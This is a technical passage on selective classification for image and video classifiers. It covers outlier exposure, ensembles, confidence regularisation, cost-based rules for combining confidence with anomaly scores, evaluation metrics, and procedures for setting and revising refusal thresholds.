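*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a test of outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The method improved detection on most of six collections with novel classes, but not on handwritten digits, probably because these differ so much from photographs. It also made the classifier less accurate, by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, such as noisy or blurred photographs of the same ten classes. The researchers attribute this loss to training the network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs. They tested only one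 type of network and one collection of outliers, so the loss may be larger or smaller with others.

A loss of that size can easily cancel the benefit. Suppose that out of 1,000 inputs, 100 have a covariate shift and 10 belong to novel classes. If accuracy on the shifted inputs drops by 10 percentage points, the predictor makes 10 more errors. Even if outlier exposure led it to abstain on all 10 novel inputs, the total number of errors would not fall unless it also abstained on some of the shifted inputs it now gets wrong.

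Outlier exposure can also make it harder to detect errors on known classes. Zhu and colleagues tested it on three networks trained on CIFAR-100, with thresholds that accepted 95% of correct predictions. The share of wrong predictions accepted rose in all three networks, from 66% to 71%, from 57% to 63% and from 63% to 70%. They argue that this happens because training a network to separate normal inputs from outliers brings its confidence in correct and incorrect predictions closer together.

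A more direct approach is to add a "none of these" class and use the outliers as its training examples. The predictor can then assign an input to that class instead of spreading all its probability over classes that don't fit. Unlike ordinary training, this also encourages the predictor to learn features that separate its own classes from the outliers.

Those features may not work for other outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports another experiment, in which a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. A network with only two ordinary classes is an extreme case, but the limitation is general. The extra class suits a system whose unwanted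 inputs are predictable, such as a chest X-ray classifier that sometimes receives X-rays of feet. It is much less suited to a self-driving car, which keeps encountering new kinds of object.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Other methods measure disagreement between several versions of a predictor. An ensemble consists of copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting values. Bayesian methods estimate a range of plausible parameters for one network and average the predictions over that range. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this by running a single network many times with a random set of neurons switched off each time.

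The total uncertainty has two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Suppose two networks label a photograph "cat" or "dog". If both give each answer 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each network's own prediction, so the disagreement is zero. In this case the photograph itself is ambiguous. If one network gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives "dog" 0.99, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit. But each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits, which indicates that the training data did not determine the answer.

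The choice of score can affect whether a system abstains. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two scores for ensembles, the entropy and the average of the networks' highest probabilities. In the second case above, that average is 0.99, so a system using it would accept the photograph even though the networks' predictions contradict each other.

Ensembles can improve the ranking of predictions, and Rabanser and Papernot found that combining different models helped more than rescaling one model's confidence. But disagreement among an ensemble's models is an unreliable sign of a novel class. It shrinks as ordinary training data grows, as in the earlier test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, and would vanish with unlimited ordinary data even though novel classes would still exist.

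These methods also take more computation. Geifman and El-Yaniv ran Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes per image, and it did slightly worse than the softmax confidence from a single pass. If one pass takes 40 milliseconds, 100 sequential passes would take four seconds.

### Training to recognise wrong predictions

Some recent methods train the predictor to be less confident when it is wrong. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* does this for predictors that combine several kinds of data. In its main experiments, a network identifies human actions from video and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. The network makes one prediction from each source and a third from both together.

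The researchers noticed that when the combined prediction was wrong, it was often less confident than one of the single-source predictions, probably because the sources conflicted. This happened much less often when the combined prediction was right. They therefore added a penalty for it:

L_acl = ½ × [max(0, conf₁ − conf) + max(0, conf₂ − conf)]

Here conf is the combined confidence, and conf₁ and conf₂ are the confidences from video and motion. If video gives 0.9, motion 0.6 and the combination 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. The network could avoid the penalty by raising the combined confidence, but this increases the ordinary loss when the combined answer is wrong. It can instead lower the video confidence, so it learns to avoid high confidence from one source when the other is likely to disagree. On the HMDB51 dataset, the penalty reduced the average combined confidence in wrong predictions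 from 0.80 to 0.63, while the average for correct predictions rose from 0.95 to 0.96.

The method also creates its own difficult examples by swapping a block of activations between the two sources, so the team doesn't have to collect any outliers. The more activations it swaps, the more of the training label it moves from the true class to an extra "outlier" class. If it swaps 64 activations out of a maximum of 256, the label is 75% the true class and 25% "outlier". After training, the system ignores the extra class and uses ordinary softmax confidence.

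The table compares the method with standard training on four collections of videos. The threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions.

| Collection | Wrong predictions accepted, standard | Wrong predictions accepted, new method | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 52.1% | 42.0% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.8% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| HAC | 66.7% | 39.4% | 82.1% | 84.9% |
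| Kinetics-600 | 61.3% | 55.9% | 81.2% | 81.5% |

These figures mean that the error rate among accepted HMDB51 videos fell from 8.1% to 6.1%, with nearly the same acceptance rate. Each part of the method helped on its own, and using both helped most. The large improvement on HAC is less certain, because the percentages suggest that the test contained fewer than 40 errors. On two of the four collections, the system still accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

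The method also helped when the researchers mixed HMDB51 videos with videos from another collection and counted both misclassified and unfamiliar videos as inputs the system should refuse. The share of these inputs that it accepted fell from 39.4% to 20.5%.

The researchers say their method needs less computation than detectors that first generate an explanation of each prediction, such as a map of the pixels that influenced it, and then check whether the explanation looks reliable. This is plausible because their method needs only the predictor's normal pass, but they give no timings. They also didn't test the method against attacks designed to fool the detector.

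Zhu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need several sources of data. It looks for "flat" solutions, meaning parameters that can change slightly without making correct predictions wrong. They report that it detects errors better than earlier methods, including under covariate shift. SURE+, a classifier by Li and colleagues, combines techniques for detecting errors and OOD inputs.

### The case for and against one system

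A predictor that abstains is simpler to run than a predictor with a separate detector. SelectiveNet needs only a small extra output, and a network trained with Adaptive Confidence Regularization needs no extra output after training. Both produce the answer and the warning in one pass. The warning also depends on the predictor's own task, so in principle the system can accept an unusual input that the predictor handles well.

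The main objection to this approach is that the same blind spot can cause both the error and the lack of a warning. A network that has never learned to tell dogs from trucks will label a dog as a truck, and a refusal output that uses the same features cannot detect the mistake. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) examines how far this problem extends in predictors that have not been retrained. One of its classifiers, ViT-B/16, describes each image with 768 activations, which softmax confidence reduces to a single number. Many small changes in the activations leave that number almost unchanged, so an unusual image can have the same confidence as an ordinary one.

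Their detector, CANARY, recovers some of the lost information. It removes the 512 directions in which the activations of correctly classified training images vary most, then measures how far the remainder lies from that of training images in the predicted class. Combined with softmax confidence, it did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. The average gain was small, with the AUROC for detecting errors rising from 0.854 to 0.855 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence predicted errors less well to begin with.

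CANARY shows that some confident errors can be detected from the predictor's internal activations. But Shin and Kim acknowledge that it can't detect an image whose activations are typical of the wrong class. No threshold on those activations could separate such an image from a correct prediction. Retraining can help if the team has examples of the problem, because the predictor may then learn the missing features. Otherwise, the system needs other information, such as data from another sensor or the output of a model trained differently. A separate detector doesn't necessarily provide this, since it may also classify these images as normal. A team can compare the options by collecting the predictor's most confident errors on held-out data and counting how many each option would reject.

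The objection that training for caution makes a predictor less accurate applies mainly to outlier exposure, which trains the predictor to be unsure about a broad collection of outside images. Three methods that don't do this made the predictor more accurate. The overall error rate on CIFAR-100 fell slightly, from 22.3% to 21.7% with SelectiveNet and 21.2% with SYNC, and Adaptive Confidence Regularization improved accuracy on all four video collections. These figures are for ordinary test data, so a team should also measure accuracy under the covariate shifts it expects.

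Training can also make the refusal policy harder to change. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate SelectiveNet network for each target acceptance rate. If a clinic found a cheaper fallback, as Google did in Thailand, then under Chow's rule, the predictor should refuse more often. A team using either softmax confidence or SelectiveNet could raise the threshold, but the SelectiveNet network would then run at an acceptance rate it wasn't trained for, and retraining it would mean testing the whole predictor again.

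Some teams can't retrain the predictor because a supplier controls it or a regulator has approved only the current version. If these teams can read its activations, they can still use a method like CANARY, which took about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card. If the supplier provides only the answer and a confidence value, teams can set a threshold on the confidence or add a separate detector. If the supplier provides only the answer, they can't use a confidence threshold.

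## Combining two warning scores and setting thresholds

Adding an anomaly detector to a predictor with a confidence value gives a team two warning scores for each input, which it must combine into one decision. The confidence value mainly indicates errors on known classes, while the anomaly score indicates inputs outside those classes. In research on this problem, an *outlier* is an input from a novel class, and inputs with a covariate shift count as normal.

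*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis) named the task of refusing both outliers and likely errors, and showed how a better outlier detector can make a worse system. In a test with 200 ImageNet classes, the energy score separated photographs of plants from normal images better than softmax confidence did. The improvement came from normal images that the classifier got wrong, which scored as more normal by energy than by confidence. This counts as better outlier detection, but a system should refuse those misclassified images. Energy was no better than confidence at separating plants from correctly classified images, and worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

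### The rule with the lowest expected cost

Suppose the loss is 1 for an error on a normal input, c for accepting an outlier, d for refusing a normal input, and 0 for refusing an outlier. For an input x, let r be the chance that the predictor is wrong if x is normal. Let g be the likelihood ratio p(x | outlier) / p(x | normal), which is above 1 if inputs like x are more common among outliers than among normal inputs. Let π be the share of inputs that are outliers.

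If q is the probability that x is an outlier, the expected costs are:

accepting: (1 − q) × r + q × c

refusing: (1 − q) × d

The system should accept when the first is no larger than the second. Dividing both by 1 − q gives r + c × q/(1 − q) ≤ d. By Bayes' rule, the odds q/(1 − q) equal g × π/(1 − π), so the system should accept when:

r + c × g × π/(1 − π) ≤ d

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proved that this rule, combined with the best possible classifier, has the lowest expected cost. Without outliers, π is 0 and the rule reduces to Chow's.

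With the earlier costs of $5 for an error and $1 for a refusal, and an assumed cost of $10 for accepting an outlier, d is 0.2 and c is 2 in units of one error. If 5% of inputs are outliers, g has a weight of 2 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.105. An input with r = 0.12 and g = 1 then has a total of about 0.225, which is over the limit of 0.2, so the system should refuse it. Accepting it has an expected cost of 0.214, compared with 0.19 for refusing it.

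The two terms, 0.12 and 0.105, are each below the limit of 0.2, so a system with a separate threshold for each term would accept the input. Stricter thresholds don't solve the problem, as two more inputs show.

| r | g | Total | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.225 | Refuse |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.161 | Accept |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.146 | Accept |

To refuse the first input, the team must set the limit on r below 0.12 or the limit on g below 1. With a limit on r that low, the team would also refuse the second input, and with a limit on g that low, it would also refuse the third. The team can't classify all three inputs correctly with any pair of limits, because a moderate risk of error and a moderate risk of being an outlier can add up to too much risk.

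*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent rule and describes it as a confidence threshold that varies by input. In the example, the required confidence is 0.8 + 0.105g. It is 0.8 for an input that never occurs among outliers (g = 0) and 0.905 for one with g = 1. When g is above about 1.9, the required confidence exceeds 1, so no prediction can meet it.

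The decision also depends on π, the share of inputs that are outliers. If that share were 1% instead of 5%, the first input's total would be 0.14 and the system should accept it. The decision changes at a share of about 3.8%. Xia and Bouganis point out that a team can choose its costs but cannot control the share of outliers and probably knows little about it.

### Replacing costs with limits

Some teams can't measure the harm of a wrong diagnosis and the harm of an unnecessary referral in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Paplham show that these teams can instead set limits, such as accepting at least 70% of normal inputs and at most 20% of outliers, and minimise errors within them. The best rule again compares r + μg with a threshold, where μ is a fixed weight.

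They illustrate this with an artificial classifier of three overlapping classes, with the outliers clustered around the centre of one class. All the rules in the table use the true values of r and g, which a team would have to estimate in practice.

| Score | AUROC for outliers | Errors among accepted normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| g alone | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| r + 0.2g | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| r + μg, with the best μ | 0.88 | 13.3% |
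| r alone | 0.76 | Could not meet the limits |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics that *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies to this problem, implies that g is the best possible score for detecting outliers. But of the three scores that met the limits, g used alone let through the most errors.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, give a formula for the weight. A team chooses t, the smallest share of normal inputs it is willing to accept, and a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how much accepted outliers matter compared with the error rate among accepted normal inputs. The score is:

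r + [α × t/(1 − α)] × g

The team then sets the threshold so that the system accepts a share t of normal data. The formula doesn't contain π, which Franc and colleagues consider an advantage because π is usually unknown and changes over time. But a team that cares about total cost still needs a rough idea of π to choose α. With t = 0.9, the costs and outlier share in the earlier example correspond to an α of about 0.10. The seemingly neutral choice of 0.5 would give g a weight of 0.9, more than eight times the weight implied by the example.

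### Why normal data are not enough

The predictor's confidence provides an estimate of r, but g also depends on the outliers. Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, the best rule is not *PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable* from normal data alone. This means that no method is guaranteed to come close to the best rule with high probability for every kind of outlier, however many normal examples it has.

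The reason is the same as in the earlier example of outliers centred on 2 or −2, where it was impossible to tell from the normal data which side the outliers were on. The proof doesn't rule out methods that assume something about outliers, such as that they lie far from the training data. Such methods work when the assumption is correct.

Franc and colleagues avoid the problem by using unlabelled inputs from the working system, which contain some outliers. Their method, POSCOD, trains a second model to distinguish these inputs from the training data. If the two sets are the same size, the odds that an input came from the working system are 1 − π + πg, and g can be calculated from them.

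The ImageNet test gave equal weight to errors and outliers (α = 0.5). The table shows the mean of the error rate on accepted normal images and the share of outliers accepted, averaged over all acceptance targets. Lower is better. SSB-hard and NINCO contain classes similar to those in ImageNet.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 17.5% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
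| Learned g alone | 14.3% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Confidence and the best published anomaly score listed | 17.0% | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| Confidence and learned g | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.4% |

Combining the scores helped far more when the second score was a good estimate of g. Published anomaly scores, which don't use examples of the outliers, helped with textures but hardly at all with similar classes.

The conditions favoured POSCOD, because half of its unlabelled images were outliers from the same collection as the test images. Franc and colleagues report that its advantage holds for a wide range of outlier shares, but the estimate is more sensitive to error when outliers are rare. Overestimating odds of 1 by 5% raises g from 1 to 1.1 if half the inputs are outliers, but from 1 to 2 if only 5% are outliers.

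Training on outliers that differ from those in the test can give worse results than training on none. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a combined rule for a CIFAR-100 classifier and tested it on images of house numbers. The average cost was 0.221 when the training mixture contained house numbers and 0.315 when it contained a different collection of outliers, slightly worse than the 0.307 for softmax confidence alone. Combining confidence with an anomaly score fitted only to normal data gave the lowest cost, 0.205.

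When g is only a rough estimate, adding the scores isn't always the best way to combine them either. Xia and Bouganis propose SIRC, which multiplies the estimated risk of error by a factor that grows as the input looks less normal:

score = (1 − confidence) × (1 + e^(−b(S − a)))

Here S is a second score that is lower for outliers, a is three standard deviations below the average of S on normal data, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. An average input has its risk multiplied by 1.05, and an input five standard deviations below average by 8.4. The ranking of most normal inputs stays nearly the same, which protects the detection of ordinary errors. But a very small risk remains small after multiplication, so an outlier with a confidence of 0.999 scores only 0.008 even when its risk is multiplied by 8.4. Franc and colleagues found that SIRC sometimes did better than addition when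 used with published anomaly scores, but much worse when used with a good estimate of g.

### Two thresholds and how to score them

Li and colleagues' system accepts an input if its OOD score and confidence are at least the thresholds τ_OOD and τ_ID, respectively, where a higher OOD score means a more normal input. This rule can't match the best rule when r and g are known, but it works with scores in unrelated units, and each refusal has a clear reason.

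To evaluate such systems, they define DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring". Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are normal and correctly classified. Recall is the number of those inputs divided by the number of all normal inputs. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has 1,000 normal inputs and 500 outliers. The system accepts 800 normal inputs, 720 of them correctly classified, and 100 outliers. Precision is 720/900, or 0.80, recall is 720/1,000, or 0.72, and F1 is 0.76. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data. Normal inputs that the predictor gets wrong still count in the denominator of recall, so a more accurate predictor can raise DS-F1 even if the warnings are no better.

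Their other measure, DS-AURC, covers the whole range of thresholds. For each share of normal inputs accepted, it takes the pair of thresholds with the lowest error rate among accepted inputs, counting every accepted outlier as an error. It then averages these error rates, so a lower value is better.

Neither measure can be worse than its single-score version. Setting one threshold so low that it never refuses anything leaves a single-score system, so the search over threshold pairs includes every single-score result. Li and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but the larger search can also make a second score appear to help by chance, because it uses the test labels. Even using softmax confidence as both scores improved the CIFAR-100 result slightly, from 202.6 to 202.4, although the second copy added no information.

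The table compares softmax confidence alone with the best pair of scores. F1 is multiplied by 100 and AURC by 1,000, as in the paper.

| Classifier and outliers | F1, confidence alone | DS-F1, best pair | AURC, confidence alone | DS-AURC, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar | 67.4 | 67.7 | 202.6 | 196.5 |
| CIFAR-100, very different | 57.0 | 59.2 | 368.1 | 313.1 |
| ImageNet, similar | 70.6 | 70.7 | 241.4 | 226.2 |
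| ImageNet, very different | 79.1 | 79.6 | 98.2 | 77.3 |

For very different outliers, adding the second score reduced AURC by 15% on CIFAR-100 and 21% on ImageNet. For similar outliers, the reductions were 3% and 6%, and F1 barely changed. The search alone probably can't explain the reductions for very different outliers, but it could explain the small F1 gains for similar ones. Choosing the best of more than a dozen second scores after the test also makes all the gains look larger. For very different outliers on CIFAR-100, the F1 gain is 2.1 points over softmax confidence and 1.1 points over the best single score.

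A score that detects outliers poorly by itself can still be the most useful one to add to softmax confidence. On outliers very different from CIFAR-100, a method called Gram had the lowest F1 of all methods when used alone (46.1) but the highest when combined with softmax confidence. A team should therefore test candidate scores in combination with the confidence score it already has.

One set of results in the paper's appendix conflicts with the definition of DS-F1. Swapping the two scores shouldn't change DS-F1, because an input has to pass both thresholds either way. But for softmax confidence and an anomaly score called ViM, the reported DS-F1 falls from 58.9 to 46.6 after the swap, below the DS-F1 of softmax confidence alone. The appendix probably contains a calculation error.

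### Improving the predictor instead

SURE+, the classifier by Li and colleagues, is trained with a loss that has three parts:

L = ordinary loss + RegMixup loss + RegPixMix loss

RegMixup blends two training images and divides the label between their classes in the same proportion. RegPixMix mixes an image up to four times with altered copies of itself or pictures of textures, and keeps the original label. The optimiser, F-SAM, minimises a mixture of the loss at the current parameters and the loss after a small step that increases it. It therefore favours flat solutions like those Zhu and colleagues look for. The final classifier uses a running average of the parameters from training. After the last round, one more pass over the training images updates the statistics that the network uses to normalise its activations.

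On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax confidence as the only score, F1 rose from 67.4 to 70.7 for similar outliers and from 57.0 to 61.4 for very different ones. Better training with one score therefore raised F1 more than adding the best second score to the original classifier. The same was true for DINOv3, a large model, when fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of this improvement comes from the higher accuracy, which raises F1 directly.

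On ImageNet with similar outliers, SURE+ did worse than another training method combined with the Mahalanobis score. That combination had the lowest DS-AURC, 139.8, while the best SURE+ result was 144.7. Li and colleagues say that every component of SURE+ contributes, but their step-by-step results are uneven. Most of the final gain on very different outliers came from RegPixMix, and adding the running average initially made those results worse. A team with limited time could try RegPixMix first.

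### Thresholds that fail on new outliers

DS-F1 assumes that the team already knows the best thresholds for the test data. To see what happens without that knowledge, Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images as outliers to choose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with ReAct supplying the OOD score. They then applied the same thresholds to a test with handwritten digits as the outliers.

| Score | F1 in validation | F1 on digits, same thresholds | F1 on digits, best thresholds |
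|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With thresholds chosen on the validation data, the pair had an F1 of 26.0. The best possible thresholds would have raised it to 31.9, a gain of 5.9 points, compared with the 1.1 points gained by adding softmax confidence to ReAct. Even softmax confidence alone, with its best threshold, did better than the pair with the validation thresholds. The best confidence threshold in the pair fell from 0.927 to 0.371, so the old threshold was rejecting many normal images unnecessarily. This is a single experiment, but the gap is large enough that it isn't safe to assume existing thresholds will suit new outliers.

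Setting the threshold on normal data alone doesn't avoid the problem, as ODIN's results on house numbers showed. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found similar variation between collections of outliers for ImageNet. The usual labels also predict difficulty poorly. Images labelled "far-OOD" in a traditional benchmark ranged from ones that shared only a visual style with ImageNet to a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet image.

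The detector's internal settings depend on the tuning data too. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that changing the outliers used for tuning could change which detector came out best. They suggest making outliers from the training data:

1. Remove some classes at random and retrain the predictor without them.
2. Tune the detector to separate the removed classes from the remaining ones.
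3. Repeat this with different classes and choose the settings that work best on average.
4. Use those settings with the original predictor.

One detector with three settings told CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.718 when tuned on images of random noise and 0.862 when tuned on removed classes. The choice of tuning data made almost no difference for a nearest-neighbour detector, which has only one setting. On ImageNet, a detector with seven settings did slightly better on similar outliers than when tuned on the benchmark's own outliers (0.781 compared with 0.768), but worse on very different outliers (0.919 compared with 0.953).

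The method needs many retrained networks, 50 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so it would take a lot of compute for a large model. Removed classes also don't represent the outliers caused by broken sensors or badly prepared files, so they are best used as one group of outliers among several.

### Setting, recording and revising thresholds

The following procedure suits a team with a confidence value, an anomaly score and some examples of likely outliers:

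1. Estimate the costs of an error, an accepted outlier and each kind of refusal. If refusing an outlier also costs something, subtract that from c. If the costs are too uncertain, set limits on the shares of normal inputs refused and outliers accepted.
2. Estimate π by inspecting a random sample of logged inputs, including refused ones. If 20 out of 1,000 are outliers, the true share is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. Repeat the calculations below for both ends of the range.
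3. Calibrate the confidence on held-out normal data, so that 1 − confidence is a usable estimate of r.
4. Convert the anomaly score into an estimate of g. If 4% of the example outliers and 2% of normal inputs have scores in a certain range, g is about 2 in that range. Do this separately for each group of outliers, because the results may differ widely.
5. Compare the cost of the combined rule with that of two pass marks and of each score alone. Choose the weights and thresholds on one set of data and measure the costs on another, so that the more flexible rules have no built-in advantage.
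6. Test the chosen rule on a held-back group of outliers, then find the best thresholds for that group. The difference in cost estimates how much the system could lose when unfamiliar outliers arrive.
7. Check that the fallback can handle the expected number of refusals. If it can't, loosen the threshold until it can, and record how many more errors and outliers the system will accept.

The team should record the thresholds with the versions of the predictor and detector, the costs, the estimate of π, the data used and the expected refusal rate for each group. During operation, the team should log both scores for every input, including refused ones. It can then apply a proposed threshold to last month's inputs to see which decisions would change before adopting it.

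If either model is updated, the team must go back to step 3. If the fallback becomes cheaper or π changes, the team only needs to redo the calculation. If the share of outliers in the earlier example rose from 5% to 10%, the weight on g would rise from 0.105 to 0.222, and neither model would need retraining. The team should also regularly label a random sample of *accepted* inputs, because reviewing refusals can reveal false alarms but not missed errors.
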